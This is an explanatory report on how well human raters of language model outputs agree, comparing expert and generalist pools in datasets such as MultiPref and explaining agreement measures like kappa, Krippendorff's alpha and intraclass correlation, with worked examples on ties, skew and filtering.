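# Agreement among human raters of language model outputs, and what disagreement between experts and generalists implies

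## What is human preference data, and who produces it?

Human preference data consists of people's judgements about the output of language models. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two responses, then records which response is better. Developers collect tens of thousands of these judgements because many requests, such as those for a bedtime story or travel advice, have no single right answer that a program could check. They use the judgements to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to compare finished models.

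Raters often disagree about which response is better. Some know the subject of the prompt and some do not, and the two groups can judge the same pair of responses differently even when the members of each group agree with each other. A model trained on the labels learns whatever they contain, so it matters whether the disagreement comes from carelessness, ignorance or a real difference in what people want.

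In this report, a *preference label* is one rater's record of which of two responses is better, or that they tie. A *rater pool* is a group of raters who met the same hiring criteria. An *expert* is a rater whose hiring criteria included training or experience in the subject of the prompt, and a *generalist* is one whose criteria did not.

### One comparison from start to finish

A typical example comes from MultiPref, a public dataset that Lester James Miranda and colleagues released in 2024. The prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and includes a numbered list of factors. The other is 53 words long, and its answer is that the choice depends on personal preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) list this pair among those on which MultiPref's raters disagreed, and they attribute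 the disagreement to length.

The rater picks the better response or records a tie, and marks a winner as clearly or only slightly better, which makes a five-point scale. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), the rater also gives separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, along with reasons.

Other projects use other scales. The simplest is a forced choice between A and B. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used six steps from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no tie but with an option to reject both responses as invalid. In the earlier HelpSteer2, raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and researchers took the difference between the scores as the preference, so equal scores produced a tie. The format affects what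 later counts as disagreement, because two indifferent raters will agree if they can record a tie but may well choose opposite sides if they can't.

The analyst then has to combine several labels into one. Two generalists and two experts labeled each MultiPref comparison. Suppose, in an invented example, that both generalists prefer the long necklace answer, one clearly and one slightly, while one expert slightly prefers the short answer and the other records a tie. The *majority label* is the label that most raters in a pool gave. For the generalists, it is the long answer. The experts have no majority, so the analyst needs a rule. The same expert labels count as neutral if the rule treats a split as a tie, but as a preference for the short answer, contradicting the generalists, if a vote for either response outranks a tie.

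A majority label also discards how strongly raters preferred a response. To keep that information, Kaufmann and colleagues count a clear preference as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0. They then subtract the total for one response from the total for the other and divide by the number of raters. For the invented necklace labels, the result is (1 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.25 in favour of the long answer, compared with 1 if all four raters had clearly preferred it.

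Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. They dropped the comparison if even those three were too far apart, and otherwise rounded their average. Three raters who answer "slightly A", "slightly B" and "slightly B" therefore produce a tie, although none of them could record one. The procedure also removes much of the disagreement before anyone else sees the data, so agreement among the remaining labels overstates agreement among the raters.

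### What the labels are for

The best-known use is to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a numerical score. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard sequence. Raters compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their labels, and the developer then tunes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. In the most common version, a larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. Developers often have only one label per comparison. To imitate this, Kaufmann and colleagues drew one of MultiPref's four labels at random for each training example. They also discarded ties, which made up 26% of the labels in their copy of the data, so a reward model trained this way gets no information about how often raters found no difference.

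Preference labels are also used to rank models. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) consists of work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people, and each model's score was the share of comparisons it won or tied. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, each model made three attempts per task and three graders judged each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the models tested, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

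Developers also use the labels as an answer key for testing *LLM judges*, language models that compare or score responses in place of a human rater. Judges are fast and cheap, and developers check whether they can trust them by measuring how often a judge picks the same winner as people do. Patwardhan and colleagues built a judge for GDPval that agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Because the judge's figure is compared with the human one, how good the judge looks depends on how well the humans agree.

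Bad labels affect some of these uses more than others. A ranking averages over many comparisons, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. A reward model learns from individual labels, and a judge's agreement rate counts matches item by item, so in neither case can a wrong label be offset by an opposite mistake elsewhere. Jha (2026) makes this distinction in *Whose Gold?*, an analysis of MultiPref's two pools, but tested the consequence only for judges and offers it as a conjecture for reward models.

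### The raters in MultiPref

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models, using 5,323 different prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Four people rated each comparison, producing 41,844 sets of labels. There were 227 raters in total, who each labeled about 184 comparisons on average. The generalists were crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The experts had a graduate degree in the field of the prompt.

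What makes the dataset useful is that both pools labelled the same comparisons and that the individual labels survive. Few public datasets meet both conditions. Jha tried two others and had to give up on them. In PRISM, each conversation has a single participant, so no two people ever rate the same item. HelpSteer2 came out with aggregated scores and no record of who gave which. (Zhang and colleagues later published its individual scores with the help of its creators.)

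MultiPref has limits too. It has only two raters per pool, which is the minimum for measuring agreement within a pool and leaves no majority when the two disagree. Its responses also date from 2024 or earlier. Models have improved a great deal since then, and their remaining mistakes may well be harder for a non-specialist to spot. Any gap between experts and generalists on MultiPref is therefore a poor guide to the gap on current models' output.

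### Who counts as an expert?

The word "expert" covers very different people. MultiPref uses academic criteria, Wang and colleagues set different requirements for each part of their dataset, and OpenAI recruited people based on their careers. In MT-Bench, an older benchmark for chatbots, Jha found 292 items labelled by both the benchmark's creators and a pool of recruited "experts". The creators know best what the benchmark should measure, but that kind of expertise is unrelated to having a degree in the subject of each question.

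| Data | What the recruiters required | Who else labelled the same items |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Graduate degree in the relevant field | Crowdworkers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, science and mathematics | Degree in a relevant subject | No separate pool |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, code | Work experience in software engineering | No separate pool |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual | Fluency in the language | No separate pool |
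| GDPval | At least four years in the occupation (14 on average for task writers), an interview, training and a quiz | An automated grader |
| MT-Bench | Recruited as "experts" | The benchmark's authors |

A biologist with a doctorate and a licensed clinician both count as experts on a question about drug doses, but they may look for different things in the answer. The biologist may care most about whether the mechanism is right, and the clinician about whether a patient could follow the advice safely. So a finding that experts disagree with generalists in one study does not apply to another study that selects its experts differently. Some selection criteria are also rather weak. Fluency in Korean qualifies a rater to judge the language of a Korean answer about tax, but not the tax advice.

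Hiring moved towards specialists in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 people who labelled data for its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). The company told staff it was cutting back on generalist "AI tutors" and said publicly that it planned to increase the number of specialist tutors tenfold. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, and platforms such as Mercor were also placing doctors and engineers with AI laboratories, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

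Wang and colleagues read this kind of hiring as a sign that specialists' labels remain valuable even to companies with the strongest models. It shows that the companies expect the labels to be valuable, but not that the labels are better, and a mistake about that would be expensive. Graders took more than an hour on average to make a single GDPval comparison. At the advertised rate for attorneys, one label on a task of that size would cost over $400, and a second opinion would double the cost.

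### Reliability and validity

If someone steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and it shows 68, 73 and 70 kilograms, the scale lacks *reliability*, because repeated measurements of the same thing don't give the same result. If it shows 73 every time and the person weighs 70, the scale is reliable but lacks *validity*, because it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure.

When two people independently give the same label, that is evidence of reliability. Agreement bears on validity only indirectly, and mostly when it is low. If two raters pick opposite winners and one response really is better, at least one rater is wrong, so low agreement limits how often the raters can be right. High agreement doesn't ensure that they are right, since raters who lack the same piece of knowledge can all make the same mistake. Similarly, two scales from the same faulty batch can show the same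 wrong weight, and their owner might trust it more because they agree.

Raters may also measure different things under the same name. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each might give the same verdicts a month later and so pass a test of reliability, but at most one would be measuring what the developer had in mind.

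### The assumption behind the majority label

Taking a majority makes sense if raters are, in Jha's phrase, "noisy instruments measuring a single underlying quantity". A rater's impression is then *q* + *e*, where *q* is the real difference in quality between two responses and *e* is that rater's error. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean impression of *n* raters has an error variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance for one rater, so averaging four raters halves the typical error. If all the raters also share an error *b*, perhaps because they all trust a confident tone, each impression becomes *q* + *b* + *e*. Adding raters then shrinks the average of *e* but does not change *b*.

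MultiPref assumes that "there is no variability in intra-group annotators", which Jha quotes from its stated limitations. Under this assumption, experts are interchangeable with one another, and so are crowdworkers.

Averaging may not remove the errors of inconsistent raters. It only removes errors that have no consistent direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that these raters lean one way. When they removed the least consistent raters from data on harmfulness, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors should not shift a mean that far. Their data consists of ratings of harm, which is contested, and they accept that treating inconsistency as random noise works reasonably well where one response is plainly better.

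There may also not always be a single quality to measure. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) construct two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost; the other recommends a single option in a dozen words or fewer. Under one set of weights on these four merits, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and under another it loses by the same margin. A rater who picks a winner is therefore also choosing how to weight the merits, usually without stating that choice.

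Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 comparisons in MultiPref where the labels for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness did not conflict. A rater's own three labels favored a different response from the one that rater preferred overall in only 0.6% of cases. When the researchers used the average of the other raters' labels instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. The raters rarely contradicted themselves, though someone who fills in the whole form at one sitting may simply make the answers agree. The figures don't show whether the other raters were careless or saw something different in the same two responses.

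## How is agreement measured on pairwise labels?

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same label. If they match on 66 of 100 comparisons, their raw agreement is 0.66, or 66%. With more than two raters, analysts usually average it over all pairs of raters. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because raters who never read the responses would still match some of the time. If two raters each tossed a coin to choose between A and B, they would agree on about half of all comparisons.

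*Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, rescales raw agreement so that this accidental matching counts for nothing:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as in the real data. Kappa is 1 if the raters agree on everything, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

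### A worked example

Suppose two raters label the same 100 comparisons, with these invented results:

| | Second rater: A | Second rater: tie | Second rater: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: A | 32 | 8 | 5 | 45 |
| First rater: tie | 5 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
| First rater: B | 3 | 10 | 22 | 35 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

The raters agree on the 32 + 12 + 22 = 66 comparisons along the diagonal, so Po is 0.66. The first rater chose A 45% of the time and the second 40%, so if they labelled at random at those rates, both would choose A on 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 of comparisons. The same calculation gives 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 for ties and 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105 for B. Pe is the total of the three, 0.345, and kappa is (0.66 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345) = 0.48, which means the raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

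McHugh points out in a 2012 tutorial for medical researchers that Pe is the right correction for chance only if raters guess on every item, independently, at the rates in the table's margins. Real raters guess on some items at most, so Pe is better understood as a reference point than as an estimate of how many matches happened by chance.

### Finer scales and more raters

The calculation above penalizes a tie against an A as much as a B against an A. *Weighted kappa* penalizes smaller disagreements less. With linear weights, the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two labels, so a tie against a winner counts as half a disagreement, and kappa for the same table rises to 0.55. With quadratic weights, the penalty is proportional to the square of the distance, so a tie against a winner counts as a quarter of a disagreement, and kappa is 0.61.

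Weighted kappa suits a five-point scale like MultiPref's, but the usual weights depend only on how many steps apart two labels are. "Slightly A" and "slightly B" are two steps apart, as are "clearly A" and a tie, so both mismatches get the same penalty even though the raters pick opposite winners only in the first case. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, advises researchers to measure reliability on data in the form they will analyse. A developer who will use only the winner should therefore reduce the five points to A, tie and B before calculating kappa.

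Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to label everything, which is rare in preference data. *Fleiss' kappa* allows different people to label different comparisons, as long as each comparison gets the same number of labels. For each comparison, the analyst works out what share of the pairs of raters gave the same label, then averages over comparisons. If four raters answer A, A, tie and B, one of the six pairs matches, so that comparison scores 1/6.

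*Krippendorff's alpha* also works when some comparisons have more labels than others. Its formula is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between labels, so alpha can be used for categories, ordered scales and numerical scores. It would suit the three to five labels that Wang and colleagues collected per comparison, if the analyst had all of them.

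For the table above, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are all 0.48. Cohen's kappa differs from the other two when one rater uses a label more often than the other does, because only Cohen's formula keeps separate proportions for each rater. Alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa when two raters label every item, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes them as equivalent. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges and reported both measures. For one judge on one benchmark, kappa was 0.289 and alpha was 0.257.

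For numerical scores, the usual choice is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters and random error. The most important choice among its several versions is whether the ICC describes one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. The ICC for the average is always higher when agreement is better than chance but imperfect.

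| Coefficient | Suitable labels | Raters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Categories | Two, or an average over pairs | Includes accidental matches |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories | The same two throughout | Hard to interpret if one label dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scales | The same two throughout | Depends on the weights |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | Equal number per comparison | Hard to interpret if one label dominates |
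| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered scales or scores | Any number, with gaps | Depends on the distance measure |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more | Versions are easy to confuse |

### What ties do to the figures

Analysts often drop ties before they measure agreement, and this makes a big difference to the result. In the worked example, at least one rater recorded a tie on 38 of the 100 comparisons. Without those 38, the raters agree on 54 out of 62. Raw agreement rises from 0.66 to 0.87 and kappa from 0.48 to 0.74, although no labels have changed. *WebDevJudge* (2025), a benchmark for automated judges of web development, similarly found that agreement rose substantially for every evaluator when ties were removed.

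Leaving out ties tends to remove the hard comparisons, so the resulting agreement figure mostly reflects the easier ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. Ties were more common when the two models were closely matched, and the median tie rate among the closest pairs was 21.1%.

Agreement figures are also hard to compare when one includes ties and another leaves them out. Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement makes LLM judges look better than they are, because on MT-Bench it exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. For the best judge, raw agreement was 0.849 and kappa was 0.511. They attribute the gap to a chance level of about one third, but that would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.77. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human raters called ties,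 while their kappa appears to include them, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. Their rule of thumb that 85% agreement on MT-Bench means a kappa of about 0.48 is therefore not safe to use elsewhere.

All of these coefficients count two ties as agreement, whatever the reason for them. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) distinguish three kinds of tie in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. Ties between equivalent responses are correct, ties on borderline pairs may fairly express doubt, and ties where one response is better lose information. When they told LLM judges more firmly to ignore citations, the judges began to record ties even on pairs where people had found a real difference. Raters who likewise choose a tie whenever a comparison is difficult can raise their agreement while making their labels less useful.

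Removing the tie option also has a drawback, because indifferent raters must then pick a side. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated experiments with and without a "no preference" option. Including it made estimates more precise, but also made them understate real differences, because the simulated observers chose it whenever a difference was too small for them to notice.

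Researchers can also create ties by deriving preferences from separate scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five people judged 612 pairs of images. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 when they compared the images directly and 0.306 when the researchers inferred A, tie or B from individual scores. Some of the apparent disagreement between people can therefore come from the rating format.

### When both raters pick the longer response

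Suppose the software shows each pair of responses in random positions, and two raters with no tie option each independently pick the longer response 90% of the time. They both pick the longer one on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of comparisons and both pick the shorter one on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%.

Kappa can change with how the same choices are labeled. Suppose two raters agree on 82% of pairs, and each picks the longer response 90% of the time. One analyst records each choice as "left" or "right". The longer response appears on the left half the time, so each rater picks left about half the time. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is 0.5, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. A second analyst records the same choices as "longer" or "shorter". Pe is now 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.

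Both analysts are correct, but they define chance differently. The first defines it as picking a side without looking at the responses, and the second as picking the longer response at the raters' usual rate. The raters agreed clearly more often than the first behaviour would produce, but no more often than the second would. Because the first method is standard for preference labels, a respectable kappa of 0.64 can come from raters who share only a preference for longer responses.

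Chance correction removes accidental matches but not agreement that comes from a common cue. The corrected score can therefore still include *shared error*, the mistakes that raters make together because they rely on the same cue or lack the same knowledge.

A kappa of 0 from the second method doesn't prove that the raters were careless either, because the longer response might really be better 90% of the time. But if the raters could tell which comparisons were the exceptions, they would tend to pick the shorter response on the same ones, and kappa would rise towards 1. The recoding therefore tests whether raters agree about the exceptions. An analyst can repeat it for any visible feature, such as bullet points or a confident tone, without collecting new labels.

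The way an analyst codes the labels can also hide real agreement. Norman and colleagues found this with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The standard software always put the chosen response in position A, so the correct label was always A. As a result, every judge had a kappa of 0, however accurate it was. For example, a judge that picked A on 95% of pairs would have a raw agreement of 0.95, but its chance agreement, Pe, would also be 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Once the researchers randomised the positions, kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

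Randomizing which response appears as A or B keeps the two labels roughly balanced, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is about 0.5 for forced choices. Kappa is then about 2Po − 1, where Po is the observed agreement, so 70% agreement becomes 0.40 and 80% becomes 0.60. In this case, kappa adds almost no information and mostly restates raw agreement on a lower scale.

### Skewed labels

Randomising positions doesn't balance the other labels that developers collect, such as whether a response is harmful or whether its sources support it. For example, in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, a legal benchmark from September 2026, Franzone, Noël and colleagues had four LLM judges label 1,139 answers to legal questions. The labels were fully supported by the documents provided, partially supported, unsupported and contradicted. The judges were models instead of people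 and labelled single answers instead of pairs, but agreement is calculated the same way.

Pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time on average. However, the judges labelled 86% of the answers fully supported, and random labelling at those rates would produce 74.7% agreement. Fleiss' kappa was (0.843 − 0.747) / (1 − 0.747) = 0.379.

The skew that Franzone and colleagues blame for the low figure explains only part of it. The same judges also labelled the same answers as correct or incorrect. Chance agreement was again 74.7%, but raw agreement was 94.2% and kappa was 0.771. The judges disagreed about support on 15.7% of answers, compared with 5.8% for correctness, and the skew magnified the effect of this difference on kappa. When chance agreement is 74.7%, each percentage point of raw agreement changes kappa by about 0.04, compared with 0.02 when chance agreement is 50%.

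Kappa can become almost meaningless when there are few items and nearly all of them get the same score. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of ratings of 28 extracted legal issues matched exactly on 78.6% and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. Six low scores can produce these figures, if one rater marks four items down by a point, the other marks down two different items by a point, and both give all the other items the same score.

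Some statisticians prefer coefficients that define chance agreement differently. Bennett's S treats every available label as equally likely, and for the legal judges' labels on support it is 0.79, twice Fleiss' kappa. Gwet's AC1 uses another formula that is less sensitive to skew. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues reported AC1 and a coefficient related to S instead of kappa. For one set of 200 pairs, AC1 was 0.92 and the related coefficient was 0.84.

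The 0.79 figure is probably not the more accurate description of the legal labels, because it assumes that a guessing judge would call a quarter of the answers "contradicted", which nobody would expect. The low kappa is useful because it shows that the judges did not agree well on which answers had a problem. Raw agreement shows how often someone using the labels would run into a disagreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha, which seems the best policy, especially if the researchers also publish how often raters used each label.

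### Why several raters are more reliable than one

If each rating is again *q* + *e*, real quality plus random error, the reliability of a single rating, *r*, is the variance of *q* divided by the total variance of *q* and *e*. Averaging *k* ratings shrinks only the error, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the resulting gain in reliability:

reliability of the average = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

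| One rater | Average of three | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a dataset in which 13 people had rated the similarity of the words in each of 353 pairs. The reliability of one person's ratings was 0.59, and that of the 13-person average was 0.95. They then paid new raters to repeat the whole exercise twice. The reliability between the two new sets of averages was 0.94, compared with 0.57 when using a single rating from each set.

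The formula counts any error the raters share as quality, so a very reliable average can still be wrong. It also applies only to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. Suppose, for example, that half of all comparisons are obvious and the other half are toss-ups, with no tie option. Two raters then agree on 75% of comparisons, and kappa is 0.5. For an average of three raters, the formula gives 0.75. But a majority vote of three raters is still random on the toss-ups, so two separate majorities of three also agree on only 75% of comparisons, and their kappa stays at 0.5. Extra raters improve a majority label only where each rater is more likely to choose one side than the other.

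Reliability figures for combined labels and single labels are easy to confuse, but they are not directly comparable. In *PsyAgent* (2026), raters scored simulated characters on seven-point scales and also chose between pairs of dialogues. The published reliability was between 0.56 and 0.61 for the average of several raters' scores on three of the scales, and 0.52 for individual raters' choices. If three people gave the scores, as they did the preferences, the reliability of one person's scores was only about 0.3, lower than that of the choices.

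The same mistake can make an LLM judge look better than people. Suppose one response is always better and each person independently picks it 80% of the time. Two people agree on 68% of comparisons. The majority of three people picks the better response about 90% of the time, so a judge that is as accurate as one person agrees with that majority on 74% of comparisons. A developer who compares 74% with 68% will conclude that the judge is more accurate than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) identifies this problem in earlier comparisons of judges and people. One of its remedies is to treat the judge as one more rater and measure its agreement with each person separately.

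### How much agreement is enough?

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values below zero are "poor", from zero to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists judged how likely patients were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg, with a kappa of 0.208, which falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair". Most diagnostic imaging studies that report kappa still interpret it using this scale, according to the systematic review *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*.

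Other guidelines are stricter. Hallgren cites Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, as advising researchers to discount conclusions based on values below 0.67 and to draw firm ones only above 0.80. McHugh considers anything below 0.60 inadequate, so she would reject a kappa of 0.5 that another scale labels "moderate agreement". She reasons that when two laboratory readings conflict, at least one is wrong, and a patient may be harmed as a result. This reasoning applies well to a factual question with a checkable answer, but much less well to whether advice about a necklace should be long or short.

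In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) object to any fixed threshold. They put typical agreement values at 0.3 to 0.5 for tests of user preference and 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of toxic comments. A threshold of 0.6 would exclude most preference data, including data that is adequate for ranking models over thousands of comparisons.

A more basic objection is that the coefficients depend on the items as well as the raters. Hallgren imagines the same people rating the empathy of two groups of therapists. They agree well on a group with mixed skills but poorly on a highly trained one, because nearly everyone in it deserves a 4 or a 5 and small rating errors cause most of the differences between scores. Preference labels have the same problem. If the variance of real quality differences is 2 and the variance of error is 1, reliability is 2/3. If newer models' responses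 are closer in quality and the first variance falls to 0.5, reliability drops to 1/3, even though the raters are just as careful. A lower kappa on a newer dataset is therefore weak evidence that its raters were worse.

Still, a project that sets a threshold in advance at least has to measure agreement. Wong and colleagues themselves complain that some of the most cited datasets in machine learning, such as the image collection ImageNet, never came with a reliability figure. They suggest getting a baseline by having the same items labelled again with one thing changed, such as the instructions or the rater pool, though comparing two pools needs extra care.

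A single kappa value can look more precise than it is. McHugh approximates the standard error as the square root of Po(1 − Po) / (*n*(1 − Pe)²), where *n* is the number of comparisons. For the worked example it is 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.48 runs from 0.34 to 0.62, a range that includes fair, moderate and substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. With 1,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.44 to 0.53.

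Even that interval may be too narrow, because the formula treats every comparison as independent. Comparisons in MultiPref often share a prompt or a rater, so one confusing prompt or careless rater affects several results. Analysts can allow for this by recalculating kappa many times on random samples of whole prompts or whole raters. No interval accounts for the choice of what to count as chance agreement. The two raters who favour long responses score 0.64 or 0 depending on that choice, and more comparisons would make both figures more precise but would not help analysts choose between them.

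## How much do raters from the same pool agree, and why do they disagree?

Leaving ties aside, two raters from the same pool typically pick the same response in between 55% and 80% of comparisons. Each study's rate depends on the raters, how similar the responses are, how the researchers phrase the question and which labels they discard.

### Reported figures

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), contractors chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post and agreed with one another 72% of the time. The researchers had kept only contractors who agreed with them often enough during training. The researchers also did part of the task themselves and agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers' agreement varied with the type of comparison, from about 65% when both summaries came from the same model to about 80% when a person had written one of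 them. It was 95% on comparisons they had discussed, though discussion can spread one person's opinion as well as correct oversights.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the contractors whose labels trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed more often, at 77.3%. This is less surprising given that the test looked for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different demographic groups, neither of which obviously makes people agree.

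Zheng and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare model answers for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. On the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, two raters agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded. Of 721 pairs of votes, 479 contained no tie. The percentages imply that both raters recorded a tie in only about 66 of the other 242 pairs, and that in the rest one recorded a tie and the other picked a winner.

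*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) also reports about 63%, but that is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. It shouldn't be grouped with the other figures, which compare raters within one pool.

Newer figures vary more. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic way to generate preference data, reports human agreement of nearly 80% on 300 prompts, with ties allowed. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people chose between replies in emotional conversations and agreed 57.6% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people labeled each of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*,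 Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 computer science students to label 720 pairs from Bai and colleagues' published dataset.

| Source | Raters and task | Label scale | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors, summaries | Nine points, reduced to a winner | Raw, no ties | 72% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mostly graduate students, chatbot answers | A, B or tie | Raw, no ties | 81% |
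| *AttuneBench* | Three people, emotional conversations | A or B | Raw, no ties | 58% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Screened for attention, persuasive arguments | A or B | Raw, no ties | 56% |
| Zheng and colleagues | As above | A, B or tie | Raw, with ties | 63% |
| *TaP* | Annotators, varied prompts | A, B or tie | Raw, with ties | Nearly 80% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Students, chatbot answers | A, B or none | Raw, with ties | 59% |
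| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors, varied prompts | Ranking of several responses | Raw, from rankings | 73% and 77% |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three per pair, dementia care | Three labels | Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Two generalists and two experts per pair | Five points | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | US-based generalists | Difference between two scores | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
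| Dsouza and Kovatchev | As above | Five points | Weighted kappa | 0.43 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Separate pools for each subject | Six points | Weighted kappa, after filtering | 0.890 |

Only rows that use the same measure can be compared, and only loosely, because the tasks differ. All the weighted kappas use quadratic weights. Among the raw agreement figures without ties, 72% for summaries corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44, and 56% for persuasiveness corresponds to about 0.12. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of coefficient. Raters may disagree more about persuasiveness because each reports which argument persuaded them.

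*AttuneBench* links its low agreement to differences between its raters. The least similar pair, a woman under 25 with anxiety and a man of 25 to 34 with no diagnosis, had a kappa of −0.02, while the other two pairs were above 0.2. But three raters are too few to separate the effects of age, sex or health from the habits of one individual.

The 0.268 for MultiPref combines agreement within and between two pools, generalists and experts. Zhang and colleagues calculated it over all pairs of raters, and with two generalists and two experts per comparison, four of the six possible pairs match a generalist with an expert. The figure may be lower than HelpSteer2's 0.389 for that reason, or because the prompts and label scales differ.

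Scores for single responses can look far more reliable than any of these. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and the intraclass correlation for the average of their scores was 0.996. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.965 for one rater, which is still unusually high and hard to reach unless the responses varied greatly in quality.

### How filtering raises agreement

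*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how much agreement can rise between the first labels and the published dataset. Weighted kappa for helpfulness scores started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the instructions (for example, on whether a coherent response has to fit the earlier conversation), kept only the three closest scores for each response, and removed raters who often disagreed with the rest. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples that still had large disagreements raised it to 0.791. By then the researchers had discarded about half of all the annotations.

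The three figures don't show how much of the rise came from clearer instructions, which can make raters more reliable, and how much from deleting labels.

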